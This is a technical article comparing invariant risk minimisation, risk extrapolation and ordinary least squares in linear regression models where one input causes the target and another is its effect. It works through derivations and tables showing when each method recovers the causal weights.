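# Invariant risk minimisation, empirical risk minimisation and risk extrapolation in linear regression with spurious features: when the causal weights are recovered

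## Regression when some inputs are causes and others are effects

Linear regression predicts a number, the target, as a weighted sum of other measured numbers, the inputs. The standard method, least squares, chooses the weights that give the smallest average squared error on the available data. It does not distinguish between inputs that help cause the target and inputs that the target causes. For example, the dose of a virus helps determine how severe an infection is, and the severity of the infection affects the patient's temperature. Both dose and temperature improve the prediction of severity, so a regression trained on hospital records will use both. This causes problems in a hospital that gives patients paracetamol on arrival, because the drug changes the relation between temperature and severity but not the relation between dose and severity.

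The fever reading is a spurious feature because it predicts the target in the training data, but its relation to the target can change elsewhere. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed several ways to discard such features by comparing data from different sources. Two of them, invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) and risk extrapolation (REx, 2020), add a penalty to ordinary training, which this literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The penalty is meant to leave weight only on the causes. Whether it does so in a linear regression is largely a mathematical question and depends on how the data sources differ. Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-authored the IRM paper, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the empirical evidence for IRM over ERM was limited.

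### A model with one cause and one effect

The smallest model that shows the problem has a cause X1, a target Y and an effect X2:

X1 = N1  
Y = X1 + NY  
X2 = Y + N2

The noise terms N1, NY and N2 are mutually independent, with mean zero and variances σ1², σY² and σ2². NY is the target noise, the part of Y that its cause does not determine, and N2 is the effect noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with this model, with σ1² equal to σY² and σ2² fixed at 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) uses a more useful form in which all three variances can vary.

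Such a list is a structural equation model. Each equation gives the value of one variable from its direct causes and its own noise, and no chain of causes may lead back to its starting point. The equals sign assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, so X1 is drawn first, then Y is computed by adding noise to X1, and X2 by adding more noise to Y. Rewriting the last equation as Y = X2 − N2 is correct algebra, but it does not make X2 a cause of Y.

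An intervention changes one or more equations and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, an experimenter might hold X2 constant (a "do-intervention"), or a new instrument might raise only the effect noise. An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a year or a laboratory protocol. Each intervention produces an environment with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. The analyst knows which environment each data point came from but need not know which equation changed.

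The interventions must be restricted, because nobody can predict Y if its own equation can change in any way. Arjovsky and colleagues require the expected value of Y given its causes to stay fixed, but let the variance of the target noise change within a finite range. Earlier work on causal invariance, described below, held the whole equation for Y fixed, including the noise. This difference explains much of the disagreement between methods.

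### Why least squares puts weight on the effect

Write the predictor as a·X1 + b·X2. The causal weights are the coefficients in the equation that generates Y, with zero on every other input, so here the causal answer is (a, b) = (1, 0). Substituting the three equations into the prediction error gives

Y − a·X1 − b·X2 = (1 − a − b)·N1 + (1 − b)·NY − b·N2

and since the noise terms are independent, the risk (the expected squared error in one environment) is

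R(a, b) = (1 − a − b)²·σ1² + (1 − b)²·σY² + b²·σ2².

At the causal weights the risk is σY². No function of X1 alone can do better, because X1 carries no information about the target noise. X2 does carry some. The difference X2 − X1 equals NY + N2, a blurred reading of exactly the part of Y that X1 misses. Now raise b slightly above zero and lower a by the same amount. The σY² term falls in proportion to b, while the σ2² term grows only with b², so a small step away from the causal answer always lowers the risk as long as there is any target noise. The minimum lies at

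a = σ2² / (σY² + σ2²),  b = σY² / (σY² + σ2²).

One of the two training environments in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues has σY² = 10 and σ2² = 1. The regression weights there are about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect, and the risk drops from 10 to 0.91. In the other environment, where σY² = 20, the weight on the effect is about 0.95.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, so the weight on X2 is not a small-sample effect. Pooling the environments also leaves b positive, because the risk is linear in the three variances and the average risk therefore has the same form, with average variances in place of the originals. Reweighting the environments only changes those averages. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point about robust training, which minimises the risk of the worst training environment. Under mild conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted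 sum of the training risks, so it too keeps the weight on X2. A regression on X1 alone returns a weight of 1 in every environment, but it is difficult to know which input to leave out.

The weight on X2 can make predictions worse when the relation between Y and X2 changes. The weights from the environment with σY² = 10 and σ2² = 1 have a risk of about 83 when the effect noise has variance 100, while the causal weights still have a risk of 10. If somebody sets X2 to one million, Arjovsky and colleagues' extreme case, predictions from the first set of weights are off by roughly 900,000. The causal predictor's risk is unchanged because it ignores X2.

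### Prediction and recovery are different goals

In this model, a regression can predict well without finding the causes. Good prediction on the training mixture means low average risk over the pooled environments. Least squares minimises this risk, so it is the best linear predictor by that standard. Good prediction in new environments depends on which environments can occur. Recovery means that the estimated weights equal the causal weights, exactly or in the limit of unlimited data.

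All of these goals lead to the same weights if the inputs contain no effects of Y, or if the target noise is zero, so that X1 determines Y. Otherwise, recovering the causal weights raises the risk on the training data, from 0.91 to 10 in the example.

The causal weights also do not always predict best in new environments. Suppose that only σ1² differs between environments, both in training and later. The least-squares weights add up to one, so the σ1² term vanishes from their risk. They therefore predict equally well in every environment, and better than (1, 0). A forecaster who is sure that nothing else will change should use them. They also predict better than (1, 0) if the effect noise shrinks in new environments, since X2 then becomes a better proxy for Y than it was in training.

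The argument for using the causal weights for prediction therefore rests on the worst case. If X2 can take any value, (1, 0) is the only predictor with finite worst-case risk, as Arjovsky and colleagues observe. How much that matters depends on how seriously one takes such interventions. Using the causal weights to describe how the world works requires no worst-case argument. Krueger and colleagues, whose stated aim is prediction and not causal inference, point out that invariant prediction can sometimes exploit non-causal relationships, but that choosing an intervention requires a causal model. For example, raising X2 by one unit would not raise Y, even though b = 0.91.

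### Invariant causal prediction

IRM and REx take their central idea from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). Interventions on variables other than Y don't change the equation for Y. So if one regresses Y on all its direct causes, the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals must be the same in every environment. In the two-input model, regressing Y on X1 gives slope 1 and residual NY however the equations for X1 and X2 change. This isn't guaranteed for other sets of inputs. A regression that omits a direct cause, or replaces it with a more distant ancestor, may well differ between environments.

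Peters and colleagues use this property as a test. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, their method, invariant causal prediction, tests the hypothesis that a single regression on those inputs fits all environments, with residuals that have the same distribution in each environment and are independent of the inputs used. The method returns the inputs that appear in every subset for which this hypothesis is not rejected.

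The tests check somewhat less than the full distribution. One version predicts each environment's data using a regression fitted to the other environments, then applies an F-test to the prediction errors. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments.

Working through the two-input model with unlimited data shows how much depends on which variance changes:

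| What differs between environments | Subsets with an invariant regression | Output |
|---|---|---|
| σ1² only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| σ2² only | empty set, {X1} | empty |
| σ1² and σ2² | {X1} | {X1} |
| σY², alone or rising together with σ1² | none | no cause named |
| nothing | all four | empty |

When only σ1² changes, the regression on both inputs is the good non-causal predictor from before. It is invariant, but the intersection removes X2. When only σ2² changes, the distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes the test and the intersection is empty. Such data can show that X2 is not a cause but cannot show that X1 is one. Peters and colleagues note that in larger models, too, interventions on descendants of Y only rule out those variables as causes. They also prove that, in a linear Gaussian model, the method identifies every cause if each input receives its own intervention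 that shifts its mean or changes its noise variance.

When the target noise changes, even the correct subset {X1} fails, because its residual variance differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues open with an example of this and give it as a reason to seek a different method.

### Caution and cost

Taking the intersection makes the method conservative. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the output contains no false cause. If the true set of causes passes its own test, the intersection cannot contain anything outside that set. The guarantee holds for any collection of environments, however uninformative, because the method can always return the empty set, as it does with a single environment.

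Peters and colleagues checked this on 100 simulated settings with 1,000 data sets each. Their method kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5 per cent, while every competing method had a rate of 40 per cent or more in some settings. It was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, performing best in 23 of the 100 settings, against 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

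A study of American pupils in the same paper shows how cautious the method is on real data. The target was whether a pupil went on to get a bachelor's degree, and the two environments were pupils living closer to a four-year college than the median distance of 10 miles and pupils living farther away. Of 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed the method's test. Only two variables had an effect whose confidence interval excluded zero: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. Other variables may also matter, but the data gave no way to tell, so the method left them out. This is a limitation for recovery in the sense used here, because an output that omits true causes does not supply the causal weights.

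The practical obstacle is the number of subsets, which doubles with each additional input. Thirteen inputs have 8,192 (2¹³) subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set survives or the surviving subsets have no input in common, but in both cases the answer is empty. A non-empty answer requires the full search. Analysts can limit the number of causes they consider, or first shortlist inputs with an ordinary regression method. Shortlisting weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, provided the shortlist contains all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α. For a yeast data set with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues did both, shortlisting ten genes per target and testing subsets of at most three.

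IRM and REx also look for invariance, but instead of searching, they adjust the weights continuously, as ordinary training does. Both replace equality of the residual distributions with a weaker condition. IRM requires the same final predictor to be optimal in every environment, while REx requires the risks to be equal. Arjovsky and colleagues see smoothness as a further advantage, because data that are only approximately invariant should then yield an approximately invariant answer, whereas a hypothesis test must accept or reject. However, dropping the tests also removes the bound on false causes. The risk at the causal weights is the target noise variance σY², so if σY² varies between environments, the correct answer (1, 0) satisfies IRM's condition but violates REx's.

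## How ERM, IRM and REx choose the weights

All three methods predict Y by a weighted sum v·X, where the vector v holds one weight for each of d inputs. In the model with one cause and one effect, v is the pair (a, b). The data come from m training environments, and the risk in environment e is

R_e(v) = E_e[(Y − v·X)²],

where E_e stands for the average over that environment's distribution. ERM pools the data, so each environment counts in proportion to its number of data points. With equal numbers this comes to

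ERM: minimise Σ_e R_e(v),

where Σ_e adds up over the training environments. IRM and REx keep this sum and add a condition that compares the environments.

### IRM as a two-level problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the inputs into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination w∘Φ invariant if a single w is the best possible choice on top of Φ in every environment. Their problem reads

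IRM: minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,  
subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all alternatives w̄, for every training environment e.

The IRM optimisation problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. In linear regression, Φ is a matrix, w is a vector with one weight per feature, and together they give the input weights v = Φᵀw.

If Φ passes on only X1, the best w is 1 in every environment, so the causal weights (1, 0) satisfy the constraint. If Φ passes on both inputs unchanged, the best w is the least-squares solution. This solution differs between Arjovsky's two environments, so the constraint excludes this representation.

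For squared error, the best unrestricted w is the conditional mean of Y given the features. Full invariance therefore requires this conditional mean to be the same in every environment, at all feature values that the environments share. Restricting w to be linear weakens this requirement, since only the best linear coefficients have to agree. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a representation that outputs zero for every input. No linear w can improve its predictions, so it meets the weaker requirement even if the mean of Y differs from zero. They rely on the risk term to discard it, because its error is large.

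### From the constraint to IRMv1

Solving the problem directly would require rerunning m inner regressions after every change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty λ·D(w, Φ, e). Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares solution. The opening example of their paper shows why it fails. Let the representation pass on X1 and c·X2, where the number c controls how much of the effect gets through, and hold w at (1, 0). The prediction is then X1 whatever c is. But unless c is zero, the second feature would help, so w is not optimal and only c = 0 gives an invariant predictor. Least squares compensates for a small c with a large coefficient, 0.91/c in the environment with σ1² = σY² = 10 and σ2² = 1. The penalty there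 works out as

D_dist = 0.83 × (1 + 1/c²) for c ≠ 0.

The penalty is about 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01. At exactly c = 0 it drops to zero, because the second feature has disappeared. A search that follows the slope of the penalty will move away from the right answer. The penalty also shrinks as c grows. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero for large c. In this example it levels off at 0.83, but a representation dominated by the effect still gets a lower penalty than one that nearly excludes the effect. Heavy regularisation of the inner regression did not help.

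The trouble comes from a matrix inverse. Least squares solves the normal equations

E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E_e[Φ(X)Y],

and the matrix on the left is nearly singular when c is small. The replacement penalty leaves the equations unsolved and takes the squared difference between their two sides:

D_lin = ‖E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E_e[Φ(X)Y]‖².

This is zero exactly when w is optimal in environment e. In the example it equals 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

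D_lin has a loophole, though. Multiply Φ by a small number γ and divide w by γ. The predictions and risks stay the same, but D_lin shrinks by a factor of γ², so any predictor can get a penalty close to zero. The solution is to fix w. A change in w can always be absorbed into Φ, so fixing w at some non-zero value excludes no predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues go further and use a single feature with w fixed at the number 1. Φ is then one row of weights, which is v itself. All that remains to check is whether multiplying the whole prediction by some other number s would lower the risk:

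IRMv1: minimise Σ_e [ R_e(v) + λ·(dR_e(s·v)/ds at s = 1)² ].

The derivative is positive if the predictions in environment e are too large in scale and negative if they are too small. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM. The formula works for any differentiable loss. For squared error, the penalty is four times D_lin, and the factor of four can be absorbed into λ. On sampled data, squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative would inflate the penalty, so the paper multiplies two estimates from separate random batches.

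For squared error, with Ŷ = v·X, the derivative equals 2·E_e[Ŷ(Ŷ − Y)]. It is zero if Ŷ is always zero, or if a regression of Y on Ŷ (without an intercept) has slope 1. ERM on equal amounts of data from Arjovsky's two environments gives a weight of 0.0625 to the cause and 0.9375 to the effect. Regressing Y on those predictions gives a slope of 0.985 in the first environment and 1.008 in the second. So a predictor that relies almost entirely on the effect comes close to satisfying the condition, and a small λ would hardly change it.

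### The feasible predictors

By the chain rule, the derivative in IRMv1 equals v·∇R_e(v), where the gradient ∇R_e(v) lists the derivatives of the risk with respect to each weight. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues uses this to describe every linear invariant predictor. A weight vector v can be written as Φᵀw, with w optimal in every environment, if and only if

v·∇R_e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

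To prove this, we first fix Φ. Changing w then moves the input weights within a subspace through the origin. The point v minimises the risk in that subspace exactly when the gradient at v is perpendicular to the subspace. Since v lies in the subspace, the gradient is then perpendicular to v. Conversely, if the gradients of all environments at v are perpendicular to v, we can take the line through the origin and v as the subspace. In every environment, the risk is convex and has zero slope at v along this line, so v minimises the risk on it.

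The theorem justifies using a single feature, because any linear invariant predictor also passes the one-feature test. It follows that the original two-level problem is no stricter than IRMv1's condition unless something forces Φ to have a higher rank. In the two-input model, a Φ of rank two would require v to be the least-squares solution in every environment. This is why the recovery guarantee in the same paper depends on the rank of Φ.

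For squared error, the orthogonality condition is quadratic in v. Write v_e for the least-squares weights in environment e and S_e for the matrix E_e[XXᵀ]. Completing the square gives

(v − ½v_e)ᵀ S_e (v − ½v_e) = ¼ v_eᵀ S_e v_e.

This is an ellipsoid centred halfway between the origin and v_e, and it passes through both. In the two-input model it is an ellipse:

σ1²·(a + b)(a + b − 1) + σY²·b(b − 1) + σ2²·b² = 0.

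With variances 10, 10 and 1, the ellipse is centred at about (0.05, 0.45) and passes through (0, 0), the least-squares weights (0.09, 0.91) and the causal weights (1, 0). The feasible set is the intersection of the ellipsoids of all training environments.

The vector v = 0 always belongs to this set, because rescaling a prediction of zero changes nothing. The causal weights also belong to it. Their prediction error is the target noise, which has mean zero whatever values the causes take, so the error is uncorrelated with the prediction and rescaling the prediction cannot reduce the risk. This argument does not depend on the variance of the noise.

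Other points may also be feasible. With one environment, the whole ellipsoid is feasible, and IRM returns the least-squares weights, the point on it with the lowest risk. Each further environment typically removes one dimension, so 20 inputs and three environments leave a 17-dimensional feasible set. IRM then selects the point with the lowest training error, which is not necessarily the causal one. The intersection can also consist of separate pieces, one of which contains v = 0, so the IRMv1 objective is not convex and the result may depend on where the search starts.

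### Worst-case training

REx grew out of the robust training mentioned earlier, known in this literature as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

group DRO: minimise max_e R_e(v).

Maximising the mixture Σ_e q_e·R_e(v) over non-negative coefficients q_e that add up to one gives the same objective, because setting q_e = 1 for the environment with the highest risk attains the maximum.

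Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted sum of the training risks. They rewrite the problem as choosing v and a ceiling M so that M is as small as possible while R_e(v) ≤ M in every environment. At the solution, the standard conditions for constrained optimisation (the KKT conditions) give non-negative multipliers q_e for which Σ_e q_e·∇R_e(v) = 0. The risks are convex in linear regression, so v minimises the sum of the risks weighted by q_e. ERM with the right fixed weights on the environments would therefore give the same answer, including a positive weight on the effect. Some robust methods subtract a baseline from each risk to stop noisy environments from dominating. This changes the multipliers, but the baselines are constants and have no gradient, so the result is still a reweighted ERM.

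In Arjovsky's example, the risk is higher in the environment with σY² = 20 for every choice of (a, b) except (0, 1), where the two risks are equal. Group DRO, which minimises the worst-case risk, therefore reduces to least squares on that environment alone. It puts a weight of 0.952 on the effect, compared with 0.9375 for ERM, so it ends up slightly further than ERM from the causal weights.

### Mixtures with negative coefficients

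To get beyond reweighting, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* allows the coefficients to be negative. Its minimax version (MM-REx) is

MM-REx: minimise, over v, the largest value of Σ_e q_e·R_e(v),  
where the q_e add up to one and each q_e ≥ −α.

The number α ≥ 0 sets how far the mixtures may extrapolate. The worst mixture gives −α to every environment except the one with the highest risk, R_max, which gets the rest. The objective then simplifies to

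R_max(v) + α·Σ_e (R_max(v) − R_e(v)),

the worst risk plus a charge for every gap below it. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, point out that a single parameter connects the older methods to this one. At α = −1/m, only the equal mixture is allowed, which gives ERM. At α = 0 the result is group DRO, and positive values give MM-REx.

A worked case shows what the negative coefficients do. Take two environments that differ only in effect noise, with σ2² equal to 1 and 2, and let σY² = 10 in both. The risk is linear in the variances, so the mixture with coefficients −α and 1 + α has the same risk as an environment with σ2² = 2 + α. No training environment was that noisy. This is also the worst mixture for every v, so MM-REx performs least squares for the extrapolated environment, and the weight on the effect is 10/(12 + α):

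| α | Effect noise in the extrapolated environment | Weight on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 2 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 100 | 0.09 |

The weight on the cause is one minus this, so both weights approach the causal values as α grows. If something else varies in the training data, the weights can approach other values, because MM-REx extends whatever differences are present there.

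Extrapolated environments need not exist. With α = 8, the opposite mixture in this example has coefficients 9 and −8, which would correspond to an effect noise variance of −7. Krueger and colleagues note that their mixtures can assign negative probabilities to some data points, and call the results quasiprobability distributions. Negative coefficients also mean that training may raise the error in an easy environment to narrow the gap with a harder one. Krueger and colleagues describe this as counter-intuitive but sometimes necessary for good predictions in other environments.

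### The variance penalty

The version that most later work uses, V-REx, replaces the worst case with a penalty:

V-REx: minimise Σ_e R_e(v) + λ·Var(R_1(v), …, R_m(v)).

The variance is taken across the m risks, so it measures how much the average error differs between environments, not how much errors vary within one. Krueger and colleagues found this version simpler and more stable to train than MM-REx. Setting λ = 0 again gives ERM.

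The penalty acts on differences between pairs of risks. Summing (R_i − R_j)² over all ordered pairs and expanding the squares gives 2m·Σ_i R_i² − 2·(Σ_i R_i)². Dividing by 2m² leaves the mean of the squared risks minus the square of their mean, which is the variance. Hence

Var(R_1, …, R_m) = (1/2m²)·Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)².

With two environments the penalty is λ·(R_1 − R_2)²/4.

Like group DRO, V-REx reweights the training risks, but its weights can be negative. The gradient of its objective is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇R_e(v), in which environment e has the weight 1 + 2λ·(R_e − R̄)/m, where R̄ is the mean risk. This weight is negative when R_e is more than m/(2λ) below R̄. Because the weights can be negative and depend on v, there may be no fixed reweighting of ERM that gives the same solution.

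Both forms of REx force equal risks in the limit. Let ε be the largest gap between two training risks. The MM-REx objective is at least R_max + α·ε, which grows without bound as α increases unless ε = 0. For V-REx, at least one risk lies ε/2 or more from the mean, so the variance is at least ε²/(4m), and the penalty also grows without bound as λ increases unless ε = 0. The limiting problem is to find the predictor with the lowest total risk among those with equal risks, but there may be no such predictors. If one environment has more target noise and more effect noise than another, and at least as much variance in X1, its risk is higher for every choice of weights (a, b).

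The two versions are closely related, but with two environments MM-REx penalises the absolute gap between the risks, while V-REx penalises the squared gap. The MM-REx objective in this case equals the mean risk plus (1 + 2α) times the standard deviation of the risks. Xie and colleagues propose penalising the standard deviation for any number of environments and call this equivalent to MM-REx. With more than two environments the equivalence is weaker, because the multiplier on the standard deviation that makes the two objectives equal can change from one predictor to the next.

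Xie and colleagues also interpret the penalty weight statistically. If the training environments are random draws from a larger population, the mean risk plus a multiple of the risks' standard deviation is an approximate upper confidence limit for the average risk in that population. For three environments and 97.5 per cent confidence, the multiplier is 1.96/√3, about 1.13. A weight chosen this way guards against an unlucky selection of environments, but enforcing equal risks generally requires a much larger weight.

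Krueger and colleagues note that equal risk across groups of people was already a proposed definition of fairness. One earlier proposal measured unfairness by the absolute difference in risks. Equal risk was the goal in that work, whereas REx uses it to find predictors that also work in new environments.

### Rescaling and equal error

Taken to their limits, both methods minimise total risk over a restricted set of predictors, but the restrictions differ:

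| | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on v | v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment | R_1(v) = … = R_m(v) |
| Meaning | rescaling the prediction lowers the error in no environment | the error is the same in every environment |
| Number of equations | m | m − 1 |
| Is v = 0 feasible? | always | only if E[Y²] is the same in every environment |

With two inputs and two environments, IRM's condition gives two equations in the two weights, which usually leave isolated points. REx's condition gives only one equation, which usually leaves a curve, and REx then chooses the point on the curve with the lowest total risk.

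IRM and REx can each recover the causal weights only if those weights satisfy the method's condition. The causal weights satisfy IRM's condition if the conditional mean of Y given its causes is the same linear function in every environment. They satisfy REx's condition only if the variance of the target noise is also the same in every environment.

Which assumption is more reasonable depends on the data. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to vary because real measurements differ in noise level, and because the noise level does not change the best prediction from the causes. Krueger and colleagues accept that their assumption is stronger, but do not consider ruling out interventions on Y overly restrictive. If hospitals measured the severity of an infection with instruments of different precision, the target noise would differ between hospitals and REx would reject the causal weights.

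Subtracting each environment's noise level, σY², before comparing risks could remedy this, but the analyst can only calculate σY² after finding the causal weights. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of Y instead, and report that it did not work. The two-input model suggests a reason. The variance of Y is σ1² + σY², so the adjusted risk at the causal weights is −σ1². The adjusted risks are therefore equal across environments only if the variance of the cause is stable, which is no safer an assumption than stable target noise.

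REx's sensitivity to error levels can help with prediction. Suppose the least-squares weights are the same in every environment, but the inputs are distributed differently and the linear model fits some regions badly. Those weights lie on every ellipsoid, so IRM returns them, as does ERM. If the error is higher in some environments, REx shifts the fit towards the regions that the model fits badly. Krueger and colleagues regard this robustness to changes in the input distribution as an advantage over IRM. They also concede that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could predict, so it may make the predictions equally bad everywhere.

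## Exact solutions in models with one cause and one effect

With unlimited data, the risk in each environment is an exact function of the weights. With an unlimited penalty, IRM and REx minimise the total risk subject to their conditions. For the model with one cause and one effect, this leaves a few quadratic equations that can be solved by hand. Throughout, every environment supplies the same amount of data, and any variance without a stated value equals 1. (Finite samples and finite penalties change the answers and need separate treatment.)

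### One term for each variance

The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* starts from the risk derived earlier,

R = (a + b − 1)²·σ1² + (b − 1)²·σY² + b²·σ2²,

and IRM's condition, given earlier as the equation of an ellipse, requires

(a + b)(a + b − 1)·σ1² + b(b − 1)·σY² + b²·σ2² = 0

in every environment. REx only needs the risks to be equal. Write Δ for the change in a variance from one environment to another. Subtracting one risk from the other gives REx's condition for that pair:

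(a + b − 1)²·Δσ1² + (b − 1)²·ΔσY² + b²·Δσ2² = 0.

Subtracting IRM's conditions in the same way leaves

(a + b)(a + b − 1)·Δσ1² + b(b − 1)·ΔσY² + b²·Δσ2² = 0.

Each variance that changes contributes one term to these equations. If several variances change independently over enough environments, the terms cannot cancel, so each of them must be zero:

| Variance that changes | IRM requires | REx requires |
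|---|---|---|
| σ1² (cause) | a + b = 0 or a + b = 1 | a + b = 1 |
| σY² (target noise) | b = 0 or b = 1 | b = 1 |
| σ2² (effect noise) | b = 0 | b = 0 |

A variance that stays the same across environments drops out of REx's condition, and REx then chooses the remaining predictor with the lowest total risk. The variance stays in IRM's condition, which must hold in each environment separately. Setting b = 0 in IRM's condition leaves a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1, and the total risk is lower at a = 1. IRM therefore returns the causal weights whenever the environments rule out every nonzero b.

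Of the three changes, only a change in effect noise leads REx to the correct answer, b = 0. A change in target noise leads it to b = 1.

### Solutions for particular environments

The table gives the weights (a, b) for thirteen sets of environments. The number k is the coefficient of Y in the equation for X2, and equals 1 unless stated otherwise. The last two rows have no X2, so the only weight is a, and a hidden variable H affects both X1 and Y. The causal weights are (1, 0), or a = 1 in the last two rows.

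| What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2²: 1 and 9 | (5/6, 1/6) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| σY²: 1 and 9 | (1/6, 5/6) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| σ1² and σY²: both 10, then both 20 | (0.0625, 0.9375) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| σY²: 1 and 9, with σ1² = 4 | (1/6, 5/6) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| σY²: 1 and 9; σ2²: 1 and 3 | (2/7, 5/7) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8), risks still unequal |
| σ1²: 1 and 9 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
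| σ1²: 1 and 9; σ2²: 1 and 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.43, 0.53) | (1, 0) |
| σ1²: 1 and 2; σ2²: 2 and 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.81, 0.25) | (1, 0.25) or (0.5, 0.25) |
| k: 1 and 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0) or (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| k: 1 and 2, with σY² = 2 | (0.28, 0.48) | (1.048, 0.100) or (−0.704, 0.490) | (0.34, 0.59) |
| k: 1, 2 and 3 | (0.37, 0.32) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden H; variance of N1: 1 and 3 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
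| Hidden H; variance of H: 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 |

ERM does not recover the causal weights in any row. IRM and REx each recover them in some rows where the other does not, and both fail in several rows. The equation for Y from its direct causes is the same in all the rows without a hidden variable, apart from the size of the target noise. The results differ because different things vary between the environments.

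### Changes in effect noise

IRM and REx both recover the causal weights when only the effect noise changes. Suppose its variance σ2² is 1 in one environment and 9 in the other. ERM minimises the average risk, which depends on the mean of these variances, 5, so b = 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6 and a = 5/6.

IRM's conditions in the two environments are

(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1) + b² = 0  
(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1) + 9b² = 0.

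Subtracting one equation from the other gives 8b² = 0, so b = 0, which leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 0). The total risk over the two environments is 4 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 0), so IRM returns the causal weights, (1, 0).

For REx, the difference between the risks is also 8b², so b is again zero. REx's condition does not constrain a, because a predictor that ignores X2 has the same risk in both environments for any a. The total risk is then 2(a − 1)² + 2, which is lowest at a = 1.

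REx has only one equation here for two unknown weights. It still determines b, because b² cannot be negative, so the curve of equal risks reduces to the line b = 0. With unlimited data, the size of the change in effect noise does not matter, and a change from 1 to 1.01 would give the same answer as a larger one.

### Changes in target noise

Now suppose σY² is 1 in one environment and 9 in the other. ERM again uses the average, 5, and puts a weight of 5/6 on the effect. The difference between the risks is 8(b − 1)², so REx requires b = 1. The total risk is then 2a² + 2, which is lowest at a = 0. REx therefore returns (0, 1), which predicts Y from its effect alone. Krueger and colleagues call this the anticausal model. For a general coefficient k in the equation for X2, they find that REx returns (0, 1/k), which amounts to solving that equation for Y.

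At (0, 1) the prediction is X2 = Y + N2, so the error is −N2. Its variance is the same in both environments because it does not contain the target noise. At the causal weights (1, 0), the error is the target noise, whose variance differs between environments. An unlimited REx penalty therefore gives weights further from (1, 0) than ERM does.

The same happens in the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where σ1² and σY² are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. The difference between the risks is 10·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²]. Both squares must be zero, so a + b = 1 and b = 1, which again gives (0, 1). Write t for the common value of σ1² and σY². IRM's condition is then

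t·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0

for t = 10 and t = 20. This is only possible if the bracket and b² are both zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. IRM returns (1, 0).

An analyst could not tell from the training risks that REx had gone wrong in this example. The total risk is 1.875 for ERM, 2 for REx and 30 for IRM. ERM's two risks are already close, at about 0.92 and 0.96, so equalising them takes only a small change in the weights, from (0.0625, 0.9375) to (0, 1).

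The anticausal weights can still be useful for prediction. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) that the risk of these weights stays at σ2² as the target noise grows, while the causal predictor's risk grows without limit. So if new environments differ only in target noise (or in the variance of the cause), REx gives the more stable predictions. The advantage disappears if the effect noise changes later. In Arjovsky's example, the risk of (0, 1) would rise from 1 to 100 if σ2² rose from 1 to 100.

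### When target noise also misleads IRM

IRM does not always recover the causal weights when only the target noise changes. Eastwood and colleagues tick this case for IRM in a table, but they add that a tick means recovery is possible under further assumptions. Solving the equations reveals one of the assumptions needed.

If only σY² changes, subtracting IRM's conditions leaves b(b − 1) = 0, so b is 0 or 1. The value b = 0 leads to the causal weights. Setting b = 1 instead turns IRM's condition into

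a(a + 1)·σ1² + σ2² = 0.

This equation has no real solution when both variances equal 1, because a² + a + 1 is always positive. It has a real solution when σ1² is at least four times σ2². For example, when σ1² = 4 and σ2² = 1, the solution is a = −0.5.

The predictor (−0.5, 1) can be checked directly. Its prediction is

−0.5·X1 + X2 = 0.5·N1 + NY + N2,

and its error is 0.5·N1 − N2. The covariance between the two is 0.25·4 − 1 = 0, so rescaling the prediction cannot lower the risk. The target noise does not appear in the error, so this is true at every level of target noise. The risk is 2 in each environment. With target noise of 1 and 9, the total risk is 4, compared with 10 for the causal weights, and IRM returns (−0.5, 1).

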